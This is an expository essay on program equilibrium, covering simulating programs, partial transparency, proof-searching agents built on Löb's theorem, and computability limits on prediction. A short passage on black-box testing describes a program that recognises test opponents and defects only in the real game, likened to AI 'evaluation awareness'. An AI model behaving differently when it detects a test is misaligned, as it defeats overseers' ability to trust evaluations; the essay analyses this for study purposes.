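Player 2 gets less than 6 only if both of the others respond, so player 1 has to know whom to punish. Suppose player 1's program simulates only player 2's program and finds that it defects. Player 2's program may have defected first, or it may have simulated player 3's program, found that it defects, and defected in response. In the second case, punishing player 2 would give 3 points to player 3, who defected first.

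Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by letting all the programs read one shared sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε and treats that count as the number of rounds already played. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before 0.04, so each program acts as if it were in the third round.

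The program determines what happened in the first round by running all the programs on the sequence from 0.04 onwards, and in the second by running them on the sequence from 0.35 onwards. It then chooses its action based on both rounds. Because the simulated programs use the same numbers, they all identify the same round as the current one, and the simulations can't nest more deeply than the number of earlier rounds. The simulated programs also can't detect any later round.

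Programs of this kind halt against one another with probability 1. With shared randomness, they also yield a folk theorem for any number of players, so they can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than her minimax payoff, including 6 each in the game above. If some programs are of a different kind, the paper guarantees halting only under further conditions.

Without shared randomness, each program has its own random sequence, but it can still choose the sequences it passes to the programs it simulates. This is enough for some equilibria that Oesterheld's original program can't reach, even with two players. A folk theorem also holds if each player's payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on one player's action, as in the three-player game and the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. But the paper proves that, in general, simulation without shared randomness cannot produce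 every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's theorem, however the designers write their programs. Nobody has yet worked out exactly which equilibria it can produce.

These limits restrict what cooperation simulation can support, but a designer can still foresee outcomes well. If she knows that all the programs are of this kind, she can predict that they will halt, and she can work out the result as if the players were in a repeated game, at least where randomness is shared. The claim by Critch and colleagues that designers cannot foresee "even a single game outcome" must therefore be about other kinds of program. They had in mind programs that reason about each other, which neither CliqueBot nor a program that simply runs its opponent does.

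### Programs that see only part of each other

Real institutions and software are rarely fully transparent to each other. Duclaux and colleagues mention AI models that others can question but not inspect, and agents that have little information about each other beyond the fact that the same company made them. They use transparency maps to describe such cases.

Take a finite set of programs from which both designers choose. A transparency map τ₁ assigns to each program q a belief τ₁(q), which is a list of probabilities for which program the opponent might be. If designer 2 submits q, designer 1's program receives τ₁(q) as its input instead of the text of q. A second map, τ₂, does the same for designer 2's program. The outcome map then becomes

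outcome(p, q) = (run(p‖τ₁(q)), run(q‖τ₂(p)))

Under full transparency, τ₁(q) assigns probability 1 to q, and the program game is the one described so far. If τ₁ maps every program to the same belief, designer 1's program gets no information about its opponent. If both maps are constant in this way, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

Duclaux and colleagues looked for a condition under which partial information makes no difference either. They say that designer 1 has undetectable deviations if she can always change what her program does without changing what the other program sees. More exactly, take any program p she might submit, any belief μ it might receive, and any action x. The set must then contain a program r such that

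τ₂(r) = τ₂(p) and run(r‖μ) = x

The left equation means that r looks the same as p to the opposing program, and the right equation means that r plays x when it receives μ. If both designers have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which neither designer randomises are exactly the base game's Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises.

To prove this, suppose p and q form a program equilibrium in which p plays a and q plays b, and let x be a best response to b in the base game. Designer 1 can replace p with a program r that gives q the same input as p did and plays x when it receives the belief τ₁(q). Then q still plays b because its input hasn't changed, and r receives τ₁(q) because q hasn't changed, so r plays x. Designer 1 now gets u₁(x, b), the highest payoff she can get against b. Since p and q were in equilibrium, this can't exceed her original payoff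 u₁(a, b), so a is also a best response to b. The same argument applies to designer 2, so (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

Conversely, if (a, b) is any such Nash equilibrium of the base game, each designer can submit a program that always plays her part. Neither program's action depends on the other's code, so a designer who switches programs can change only her own action, which doesn't help her.

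In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation disappears even if only one designer has undetectable deviations. The first half of the proof shows that that designer's program plays a best response, which is always to defect. The other designer would then get 0 if her own program cooperated and at least 1 if she submitted DefectBot, so her program defects too.

A designer can deviate undetectably only if every group of programs that look alike to the opponent contains at least one program for each action. Under full transparency, each program is in a group of its own, so undetectable deviations are impossible when the designer has more than one action to choose from. With eight programs and two actions, they are possible only if the opponent can distinguish no more than four groups.

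Which part of a program the opponent can see matters more than how much of it. Suppose there are a thousand programs, and the maps reveal only whether a program is CliqueBot. This is very little information, but two CliqueBots still form a cooperative equilibrium, because the maps reveal if either designer switches to another program.

Suppose that every program ends with a line that can override the rest, and that the maps reveal everything except this line. A designer can then end a program with "always defect" without the opponent seeing it. If the set contains every combination of visible text and last line, the theorem applies and only mutual defection remains an equilibrium outcome. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more informative maps always support at least as many equilibrium outcomes, although greater transparency generally led to more cooperation in their experiments.

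In black-box testing, where a tester sees what a program does on chosen inputs but not how it works, a designer can deviate undetectably. Suppose designer 2's program sees only how designer 1's program behaved in trial games against CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot. Designer 1 can write a program that checks whether its input is one of these three, gives the expected response if so, and defects otherwise. Its test results will be the same as an honest program's, so designer 2's program can't use them to predict what it will do against an opponent that isn't one of the three. Adding more test opponents doesn't help unless they include the one the program will actually face, or the program can't tell a test from the actual game.

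Duclaux and colleagues compare this to evaluation awareness, the concern that AI systems may recognise a test and behave differently during it. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids the problem because it runs its opponent on exactly the input the opponent will receive in the actual game. The problem would return if a program had a clock that revealed when it was being simulated.

### Whether knowing a choice means being able to respond to it

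Near the end of their paper, Critch and colleagues argue that the conditions allowing a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game would often let the players do something better. They start from the economist Hervé Moulin's remark that Nash equilibria are self-fulfilling prophecies. Each player has a reason to play her part only if she expects the others to play theirs, so something has to create these expectations.

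Suppose a mediator recommends an equilibrium to two players. Player 1 has no reason to depart from it if player 2 will follow it. But player 2 will follow it only if he expects player 1 to, and player 1 can't be sure that he does. She may suspect that he will choose something safer, and change her own plan. He may reason the same way about her. As they talk and reflect, their expectations and plans may keep shifting, and nothing guarantees that they will settle on the recommendation or on anything else.

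Critch and colleagues argue that if the players do settle, it is because each has come to understand the other to some extent. They ask why the players shouldn't also use this understanding to reveal commitments. An institution could adopt a rule such as "cooperate only with those who will cooperate with us" and show it to the other side by whatever means would have made its plans clear. Two such institutions could then cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the ordinary equilibrium is mutual defection.

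This is probably the closest the paper comes to defending its link between equilibrium and foresight, specifically foresight of choices. If the argument held generally, players with such foresight could usually play the program game instead, which would undermine the one-shot equilibrium that the foresight is supposed to explain.

The theorem on undetectable deviations shows that cooperation in the program game requires more than each program correctly foreseeing what the other will do. Each must also be able to respond if the other designer changes her program. Suppose the transparency maps give each program the message that its opponent is certainly CliqueBot, whatever the opponent really is. If both designers submit CliqueBot, both programs are certain about their opponent and correct. They cooperate, and each designer gets 2. But each program would have received the same message if its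 opponent had been DefectBot, so either designer could have submitted DefectBot instead and earned 3.

Many of the ways players foresee each other's choices are limited because the prediction would not change if the other player privately decided to do something else. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can predict that a rational opponent will defect without observing him. Two New Yorkers trying to meet can each expect the other at Grand Central Station because they know the city's habits. A salesman can predict what a customer will offer from records of earlier customers.

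Conversation, which Critch and colleagues have in mind, can also be enough for a Nash equilibrium without being enough for a commitment. In the stag hunt described earlier, suppose Bob tells Ann that he will hunt stag. If he really planned to hunt hare, he would get 3 whatever she did, so he would have nothing to gain by misleading her. She can therefore reasonably believe him, even though he could say the same thing and then hunt hare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who plans to defect gets 2 points more if the other player cooperates, so he has a reason to promise cooperation. A conversation that leads the hunters to choose stag may therefore not help two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

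The argument is stronger when players foresee each other's choices by inspecting the procedures that will produce them. Critch and colleagues apply it to institutions and to software that can modify itself, and they claim only that Nash conditions would "often" allow commitments too. A company that predicts another's behaviour by reading its current bylaws will notice if the relevant rule changes, and it can make its own conduct depend on that rule. But the bylaws it reads must be the ones that will govern the decision. If the other company's board can amend them in private before it acts, reading them is like reading a program whose last line is hidden.

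## Programs that act on proofs about each other, and why their outcomes surprise

Critch and colleagues base their claim about unforeseeable outcomes on programs that read an opponent's code and search for a mathematical proof of what the opponent will do.

A proof here is a string of symbols that follows the rules of a formal system, so a computer can check every step. The usual system is Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can express statements about programs because numbers can encode the text of programs. The theory assumes that the system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements.

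### Two programs that search for proofs

```
DUPOC(k), reading opponent X:
    for each string of at most k characters:
        if the string proves "X cooperates with DUPOC(k)":
            return C
    return D

CUPOD(k), reading opponent X:
    for each string of at most k characters:
        if the string proves "X defects against CUPOD(k)":
            return D
    return C
```

DUPOC stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation" and CUPOD for "cooperate unless proof of defection". The proof budget, k, is the maximum length in characters of the proofs each program considers. Both programs always halt because there are only finitely many strings of k characters or fewer.

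The budget matters even against simple opponents. If CUPOD plays DefectBot with a budget of 10 characters, a proof that DefectBot defects doesn't fit, so CUPOD cooperates by default and its designer gets 0. With a billion characters (about 200,000 pages, Critch and colleagues estimate), it finds the proof and defects, and its designer gets 1. DUPOC defects against DefectBot at any budget, because a sound proof system cannot prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates.

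The same reasoning applies to every opponent. DUPOC cooperates only if it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and since the proof system is sound, the opponent does. DUPOC is therefore unexploitable, Barasz and colleagues' term for programs that never cooperate with an opponent that defects against them. CUPOD defects only if it has proved that its opponent defects too, so it never takes advantage of a cooperator. But an opponent can take advantage of CUPOD by defecting in a way that CUPOD cannot prove within its budget.

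CUPOD looks friendlier than DUPOC because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues report that many readers expected CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily.

### Each program against its own copy

If two copies of DUPOC meet, each with a budget of a trillion characters, do they cooperate or defect? What do two copies of CUPOD do? Readers new to the problem may want to answer both questions before reading on.

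Most people expect two copies of DUPOC to defect against each other, reasoning roughly as follows. Each copy cooperates only if it proves that the other will. A proof of cooperation would then have to show that the second copy finds a proof that the first copy finds a proof, and so on. Such a proof would never end, so it can't fit into any budget, and both searches should fail. By the same reasoning, two copies of CUPOD should find no proof of defection, and should cooperate.

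Critch and colleagues describe two other ways people try to resolve the circularity, neither of which works. Some look for a chain of smaller budgets, as one might analyse a repeated game by working back from its last round. This fails because what DUPOC(k) does against its copy depends on what DUPOC(k) does, not on what a program with a smaller budget does. Others suspect that both answers are possible, but the programs contain no randomness and always halt, so each copy does one definite thing.

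For large k, the regress argument gives the wrong answer in both cases:

| | Regress argument | Actual outcome for large k |
|---|---|---|
| **Two copies of DUPOC** | Both defect, 1 each | Both cooperate, 2 each |
| **Two copies of CUPOD** | Both cooperate, 2 each | Both defect, 1 each |

The regress argument does give the right answer when k is too small for either copy to find a relevant proof, because both then take their default action.

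### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □p means that the system has a proof of p. Löb's theorem is that if the system can prove "□p → p" (if p is provable, then p is true), it can also prove p.

This is surprising because "if p is provable, then p is true" seems harmless for any p. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Suppose the system could prove that if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system could then prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. A sound system can therefore prove "□p → p" only for statements p that it can also prove, so it can't prove in general that its own proofs are trustworthy.

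Now let p be the statement that DUPOC cooperates with its copy. If we ignore the budget, each copy will find a proof of p if one exists and then cooperate, which makes p true. The system can therefore prove "□p → p" from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove p. Both copies find a proof and cooperate.

Critch and colleagues compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy and retell a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan used Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work for a patient who knows this and reasons well enough.

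Barasz and colleagues published the idea in 2014, and credit the central result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. They called the program FairBot (Oesterheld later used the name for his simulating program) and let it search through proofs of any length. They also gave a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the two programs being copies. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. From the two codes,

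□A → B and □B → A

If it is provable that both programs cooperate, then it is provable that each one does, so both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that their mutual cooperation is provable, and so they do cooperate. The argument still works if the two designers write their programs in different languages, whereas two CliqueBots would defect in that case.

### The version with a budget

No computer can run a program that searches through proofs of unlimited length. Barasz and colleagues expected their results to carry over to bounded searches, and Critch worked out the version of Löb's theorem that this requires, which appeared in a journal in 2019. Let □ₙp mean that p has a proof of at most n characters, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In the form DUPOC needs, the theorem is:

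If the system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold k̂.

For DUPOC, p(k) is the statement that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy. The code guarantees the "if" part, because DUPOC(k) cooperates exactly when p(k) has a proof of at most k characters.

The proof uses a statement that refers to itself. A standard construction in logic provides a statement ψ(k) that the system can show to be equivalent to

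"if ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then p(k)".

Any length would do in place of √k, so long as it grows faster than log k and slowly enough for the sums below to stay under k. The argument then runs:

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters. A little more text turns it into a proof of the quoted statement.
2. The system can also check its own proofs. On the same supposition, it can therefore prove that ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters. Critch expects this second proof to be longer than the first by no more than a constant factor.
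3. Together, the two proofs yield a proof of p(k). Its length is a constant times √k plus some terms of the order of log k, which is below k when k is large.
4. DUPOC(k) finds that proof and cooperates, so p(k) is true. This establishes that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then p(k). But that is ψ(k) itself, so the system has now proved ψ(k).
5. The proof of ψ(k) just given covers all large k at once, so it has some fixed length. Applying it to one particular k adds only the characters needed to write that number down. The total is below √k when k is large, so ψ(k) really does have a proof of at most √k characters.
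6. From steps 4 and 5 it follows that p(k) is true.

Suppose that checking a proof takes ten times as many characters as the proof itself, and that k is a million. Then √k is 1,000, and the proof in step 3 takes about 11,000 characters plus small additions, far below the budget. Step 5 requires a larger k, because the general argument has to fit into √k characters. If that argument took 50,000 characters, k would have to exceed 2.5 billion.

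Duclaux and colleagues later proved a weaker version of step 2 for a fully specified proof system. In it, the work needed to check a proof grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length. This bound is too large for the argument to work with a length of √k, but the argument still works with a length that grows like a power of log k.

The proof above relies on only one fact about DUPOC, which is that a short enough proof of cooperation would make it cooperate. It doesn't follow either program's search, so the regress argument is wrong to assume that a proof about two searches must follow each one through the other. Similarly, a short enough proof of defection would make CUPOD defect, so the same steps show that two copies of CUPOD defect. In both cases, the programs take the action for which they require a proof.

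The result also holds for programs that act partly at random. Critch and colleagues consider a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. When q = 0.9, this probability is at least 0.8, or 0.81 if their random choices are known to be independent.

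Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could use the same reasoning. Suppose two companies each have a firm policy of cooperating once they know that the other will, and inspectors from each have verified the other's policy. The companies then sign a document that states that both will cooperate but contains no penalties. Each company can read it, see that the other's policy will respond to it, and conclude that the other will cooperate, which makes the document true. Two companies with policies like CUPOD's could reach mutual defection in the same way, so Critch and colleagues advise institutions to move towards DUPOC-like policies before they open themselves to inspection.

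### What people guess

Critch and colleagues report in a footnote that, over several talks, they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies of DUPOC would do. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% thought the search would run out and the programs would defect.

This evidence is informal. The footnote gives rounded figures and omits the question's exact wording, and people who discuss a problem in groups don't answer independently. Still, there were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. A result this lopsided suggests that nearly everyone believed the same persuasive but mistaken argument, which Critch and colleagues say was usually the regress.

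Critch had given a similar account in 2016. He writes that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and every one either guessed wrong at first or gave a bad argument for the right answer. He says he guessed wrong too. One of the bad arguments was that the programs will cooperate because it would be better for them. By the same argument, two copies of CUPOD would cooperate, but they don't when k is large.

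Designers can't easily find out what these programs will do by running them, as they could with programs that simulate each other. The search code in the 2022 paper uses an alphabet of 100 characters, so there are about 10¹⁰⁰ strings of only 50 characters, too many to check. Critch and colleagues point out that two DUPOCs would finish in a fraction of a second if the first string they tried were the proof that they cooperate, but a designer who can put that proof first already knows the outcome.

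The guesses support the premise that designers can't foresee such outcomes *without new theory*, at least for this pair of programs. They don't show that designers can't foresee them at all, because a designer with real money at stake would have more than five minutes to think and, since 2014, could have looked up the answer.

### A mistake by specialists

Knowing the theory doesn't always prevent mistakes. The 2022 paper also introduces DIMCID, short for "defect if my cooperation implies your defection". This program searches, within a budget k, for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

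As an exercise, Critch and colleagues ask what DIMCID does against CooperateBot. They mark the question as easy and answer that both programs cooperate. It looks easy because CooperateBot never defects, so there should be no proof that DIMCID's cooperation leads CooperateBot to defect.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that this is wrong. For any opponent, DIMCID defects once k is large enough. Let p be the statement that DIMCID defects against the opponent, and q the statement that the opponent defects against DIMCID. DIMCID looks for a proof of "if not p, then q". In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so this is the same as "p or q". DIMCID therefore defects exactly when it finds a proof of "p or q":

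p ↔ □ₖ(p or q)

Adding a few characters to any proof of p turns it into a proof of "p or q". So if p has a proof that fits comfortably within the budget, DIMCID finds a proof of "p or q" and defects, which makes p true. This implication satisfies the condition for the bounded version of Löb's theorem, so for large k, p is provable and DIMCID defects.

A proof that DIMCID defects shows that the first part of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is false, which makes the whole statement true whatever the opponent does. Against CooperateBot, DIMCID's designer therefore gets 3 and the other designer gets 0, instead of the 2 each in the 2022 answer.

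With a very small budget, DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot because it finds no proof of anything. But then it also cooperates with DefectBot, and the same exercise gives mutual defection as the answer for that pairing. Both answers could be right only for a middle range of budgets, large enough for a direct proof about DefectBot but too small for the argument from Löb's theorem.

The mistake is probably better evidence for the second premise than the audience guesses are. Critch and colleagues could take as long as they liked, and they knew the relevant theorem better than almost anyone. Just after the exercise, they use much the same argument to show that two copies of DIMCID defect against each other. They seem not to have tried it on CooperateBot because the answer looked obvious. This is only one slip in a warm-up question, and it doesn't affect their main theorems. But a designer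 who relied on their answer would have submitted a program that behaves like DefectBot, believing that it cooperates with cooperators.

The correction also settles a pairing that Critch and colleagues had listed as an open problem, DUPOC against DIMCID. DIMCID always defects when k is large, and DUPOC is unexploitable, so both defect.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

The 2022 paper also left open what happens when DUPOC plays against CUPOD. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects while CUPOD cooperates. The obvious argument for this is that the two programs are mirror images, so they should take opposite actions, and DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable. But Critch and colleagues pointed out that exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof system, where statements about one action might be easier to prove than statements about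 the other.

Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It adds two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof in this system gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols. A statement therefore has a proof within budget k exactly when its mirror image does.

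Suppose DUPOC(k) plays a against CUPOD(k), and CUPOD(k) plays b. Swapping C and D everywhere in both programs, including in the statements they try to prove, turns each program into the other. Each search succeeds exactly when it did before, so each program now takes the opposite action. The former DUPOC is now CUPOD playing against DUPOC, and it plays the opposite of a. But CUPOD plays b against DUPOC, so b is the opposite of a.

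This leaves only the outcomes in which one program cooperates and the other defects. DUPOC is unexploitable, so it can't be the one that cooperates. It therefore defects while CUPOD cooperates, which gives DUPOC's designer 3 and CUPOD's designer 0. Unlike the results from Löb's theorem, this result holds for every budget, provided that both programs have the same budget.

The proof depends on the symmetry of the chosen system. If a system measured proof length in letters and spelled out "cooperate" and "defect", a proof and its mirror image could differ in length. One program's search might then succeed while the other's reached its length limit, so the argument would not settle the outcome. The 2022 paper leaves its proof system mostly unspecified, so the result confirms the conjecture for one reasonable system but not for every system the paper allows.

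Duclaux and colleagues also verified these results with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This rules out most mistakes of the kind that led to the wrong answer about DIMCID, as long as the definitions given to Lean describe the programs correctly.

### What a wrong forecast does to the equilibria

Suppose that two designers may each submit CUPOD, DUPOC or DefectBot, with the same large budget. If they trust the regress argument about copies and get everything else right, they will draw up this table:

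| Believed payoffs | CUPOD | DUPOC | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CUPOD** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **DUPOC** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Two copies of CUPOD are not in equilibrium here, because either designer could switch to DUPOC and get 3. The table has four equilibria in which neither designer randomises. In these, each designer submits DUPOC or DefectBot, in any combination, and gets 1. Someone who studied this table would conclude that reading each other's code had gained the designers nothing.

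Only two cells are wrong, the ones where a proof-searching program meets its own copy. With those corrected, the table is:

| Actual payoffs | CUPOD | DUPOC | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CUPOD** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **DUPOC** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Two copies of DUPOC now form an equilibrium that gives each designer 2. It is strict, because a designer who switches alone gets less: 0 with CUPOD or 1 with DefectBot. Two copies of DefectBot are still an equilibrium, but a weak one, because a designer who switches alone still gets 1. The pairs of DUPOC and DefectBot are no longer equilibria, because the designer with DefectBot could switch to DUPOC and get 2 instead of 1.

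An analyst with the wrong table would therefore miss the only cooperative equilibrium in the game. This supports the claim by Critch and colleagues that analysts have to study outcomes before equilibria.

The mistake might not hurt the designers, though. In both tables, DUPOC does at least as well as either alternative against every program the other designer might submit, so it is weakly dominant. Two cautious designers with the wrong table might both submit DUPOC for that reason. They would then each get 2 instead of the 1 they expected, and would be in equilibrium without having foreseen the outcome.

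However, they would have little reason to do so. According to the wrong table, DUPOC earns more than DefectBot only if the other designer submits CUPOD. If running a proof search reduced a designer's payoff by even 0.01, a designer who didn't expect to meet CUPOD would choose DefectBot. With the correct table, she could still gain by submitting DUPOC despite that reduction, because two copies of DUPOC would leave each designer with 1.99. And if the two designers agreed to aim for cooperation but used the wrong table, they would choose CUPOD and get 1 each.

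Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria for a larger set of eight programs, with slightly different payoffs. In every equilibrium where mutual cooperation is certain, each designer submits DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria.

### How much a designer of DUPOC needs to foresee

One reply to Critch and colleagues is that designers don't have to submit programs whose behaviour they can't predict. They can choose legible ones, meaning programs whose behaviour others can easily verify. DUPOC is a good example, because its designer can bound the result of every possible game without analysing her opponent. There are only three cases:

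| Opponent's behaviour | DUPOC's action | DUPOC's designer gets | Other designer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, and a proof fits the budget | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates, but no proof fits the budget | Defects | 3 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |

The other designer can't get more than 2 against DUPOC with any program, even one too complicated for anybody to understand. Two copies of DUPOC give each designer 2 when k is large, so they are a program equilibrium even if the designers may submit any halting program. The equilibrium is no longer strict, because other programs, such as CooperateBot, also get 2 against DUPOC.

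No program can defect against DUPOC while DUPOC cooperates. DUPOC reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates, and a sound system contains no such proof about a program that defects. So a designer can't exploit DUPOC with a program that finds its proof and then defects anyway. This holds even in Critch's example, where two programs run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. What one computer prints can't influence what the other prints, but a program that defects at the last moment has different code from one that cooperates, and DUPOC's answer depends on that code.

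A designer can know from one bound and one outcome that two copies of DUPOC are in equilibrium, much as she could with CliqueBot. The bound holds as long as the proof system is sound. The outcome is harder to work out, and around 95% of the audiences got it wrong. A designer who lacked the theorem would know that DUPOC is safe, but not that it does any better against its own copy than DefectBot does against its own.

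Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof, within its budget, that its opponent will cooperate. He lets each program's budget include an allowance that increases with the length of its opponent's code. He then proves that any two fair programs cooperate once both budgets are large enough, even if the budgets differ and the programs have nothing else in common. Designers can therefore foresee mutual cooperation without knowing each other's exact programs, as long as each can expect the other to submit a fair program with a large enough budget.

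The reply therefore works for designers who restrict themselves to fair programs. It doesn't cover arbitrary opponents, against whom DUPOC's designer can get anything from 1 to 3, as the table above shows. A program that would have cooperated gets 0 against DUPOC if its code is too complicated for a short proof that it cooperates. Its designer might not have foreseen this, because it depends on the length of the shortest proof in a particular formal system.

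The designers also need the model's conditions to hold. Barasz and colleagues warned that their setting is artificial, especially in assuming a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and that their theorems show what is possible rather than what is practical.

The theorem establishes that two copies of DUPOC cooperate if their budgets exceed some threshold, but it does not give the threshold. Designers whose budgets fall short of it get 1 each, the same as with DefectBot. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that two copies of DUPOC with a well-organised proof search could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate, and they left building them to others.

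## Outcomes that full access to the code does not settle

The theorem about two copies of DUPOC settled a case that most people had got wrong. But no method can predict the outcome for every pair of programs, regardless of how many theorems are proved or how fast computers become. Even when a designer can work out every outcome, she may have no way to find her best response. There are also some pairs of very short programs whose outcomes no one has yet worked out.

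### A program that contradicts its predictor

Suppose someone sells designers a predictor, a program that reads the code of any two programs and reports what the first does when it plays the second. A designer could use it to write this program:

```
CONTRARY, reading opponent X:
    ask the predictor what CONTRARY does against X
    if the answer is "cooperates": return D
    if the answer is anything else: return C
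```

CONTRARY contains a copy of the predictor and needs its own text to run the predictor on itself. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in computing, guarantees that programmers can write such a program.

Any answer the predictor returns about CONTRARY is wrong. If it returns "cooperates", CONTRARY defects. If it returns "defects" or "never halts", CONTRARY cooperates. If it returns no answer, it has failed to predict. This diagonal argument applies to every predictor, because we can write a CONTRARY for each one.

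Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to prove that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. His result leads to the same conclusion about predictors. For any program M that runs without input, one can write a second program that runs M and then cooperates. If the rules count a program that never halts as defecting, the second program cooperates exactly when M halts. A predictor that was right about all such programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

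In 1953, Henry Rice extended Turing's result to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs have or that none has. For instance, no program can decide which programs cooperate with CooperateBot. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. CliqueBot can always tell whether it faces an exact copy, because it only has to compare the other program's text with its own.

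These theorems rule out a single method that works for every pair of programs, but a designer may still be able to work out what a particular pair will do. The theorems also don't apply to programs with a known limit on their running time. If the rules admit only programs that halt within a million steps, a designer can find any outcome by running both programs for a million steps. CONTRARY would have to run the same prediction and then act on it, so it would exceed the limit and the rules would exclude it.

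DUPOC and CUPOD always halt, so the halting problem is not what makes them hard to predict.

### Best responses that no procedure can find

A designer who can foresee the outcome of every pair still has to choose among infinitely many programs. For any machine M, consider the following program:

```
p, reading opponent X:
    let n be the largest number in X's code (0 if there is none)
    run M for n steps
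    if M has halted: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

This program always halts, and so do all the opponents considered here, so anyone can find the outcome of any game by running it.

If M halts after t steps, p cooperates with every program whose code contains a number of at least t. The best response is then DefectBot with such a number added in a comment. The comment doesn't change what DefectBot does, but it makes p cooperate, so the designer gets 3. If M never halts, p defects against everyone, and the best anyone can get is 1.

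Suppose some procedure always returned a best response to p. To find out whether M halts, one could apply the procedure, take the largest number n in the program it returns, and run M for n steps. If M has not halted by then, it never will, because if it halted later, the returned program would get at most 1 when 3 was available. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

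A procedure that returned nearly best responses instead of best ones would fail for the same reason. When M halts, every program without a large enough number scores at least 2 points below the best, so any program that scores less than 2 points below it must contain such a number.

The same construction shows that no general method can check whether a pair of programs is an equilibrium. If DefectBot's code contains no numbers, DefectBot and p defect against each other, and each designer gets 1. The designer of p can't do better against DefectBot. DefectBot's designer can do better only by adding a large enough number to the code, which is possible only if M halts. So the pair is a program equilibrium exactly when M never halts.

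For example, Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose M checks these numbers in order and halts at the first exception. DefectBot and p plainly both defect, but an analyst would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture to know that they are in equilibrium.

For small machines, designers can look up the number they need. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, proved that every Turing machine with five states and two symbols that halts when started on a blank tape does so within 47,176,870 steps. A designer who knew that p used such a machine could put 47,176,870 in a comment and be sure of a best response.

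In this argument every version of p has a simple best response, and the difficulty is finding it. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) proves the stronger result that, in a large class of repeated games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response.

Neither result should worry a designer who expects to face CliqueBot or DUPOC, since she can prove what the best response to each is. A limit on code length also removes the problem in principle. If the rules allow only programs of up to 1,000 characters that halt on one another, there are finitely many and a designer could try them all, but with an alphabet of 100 characters there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts to try.

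### Players who are themselves programs

Economists have studied the related question of whether a program can always choose the best *action* against an opponent whose code it reads. Early treatments include Binmore's *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) and Anderlini's *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (1990). *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes Binmore's view that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly if it knows every detail of their design, but not while also taking part in the game.

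In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can defect without predicting what its opponent will do. Matching Pennies is harder because each player's best action depends on the other's. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs can't both always choose the best action, because the first would have to show whatever the second showed, and the second would have to show the opposite of the first.

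In other games the answer can depend on how the rules treat programs that never halt. Suppose that in the stag hunt Ann's program runs Bob's program with the text of her own as input and copies the result. If Bob's program halts, hers makes the same choice, which is the best response. If Bob's never halts, neither does hers, and if the rules count both as hunting hare, her choice is again the best response. Her program then does as well as possible against every opponent.

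If the rules instead count Ann as hunting stag and Bob as hunting hare when their programs never halt, no program can guarantee that Ann hunts the same animal as Bob. Bob can submit a program that runs Ann's program with his own as its opponent, then does the opposite of what hers does. If Ann's program never halts, Bob's doesn't either, and she hunts stag alone.

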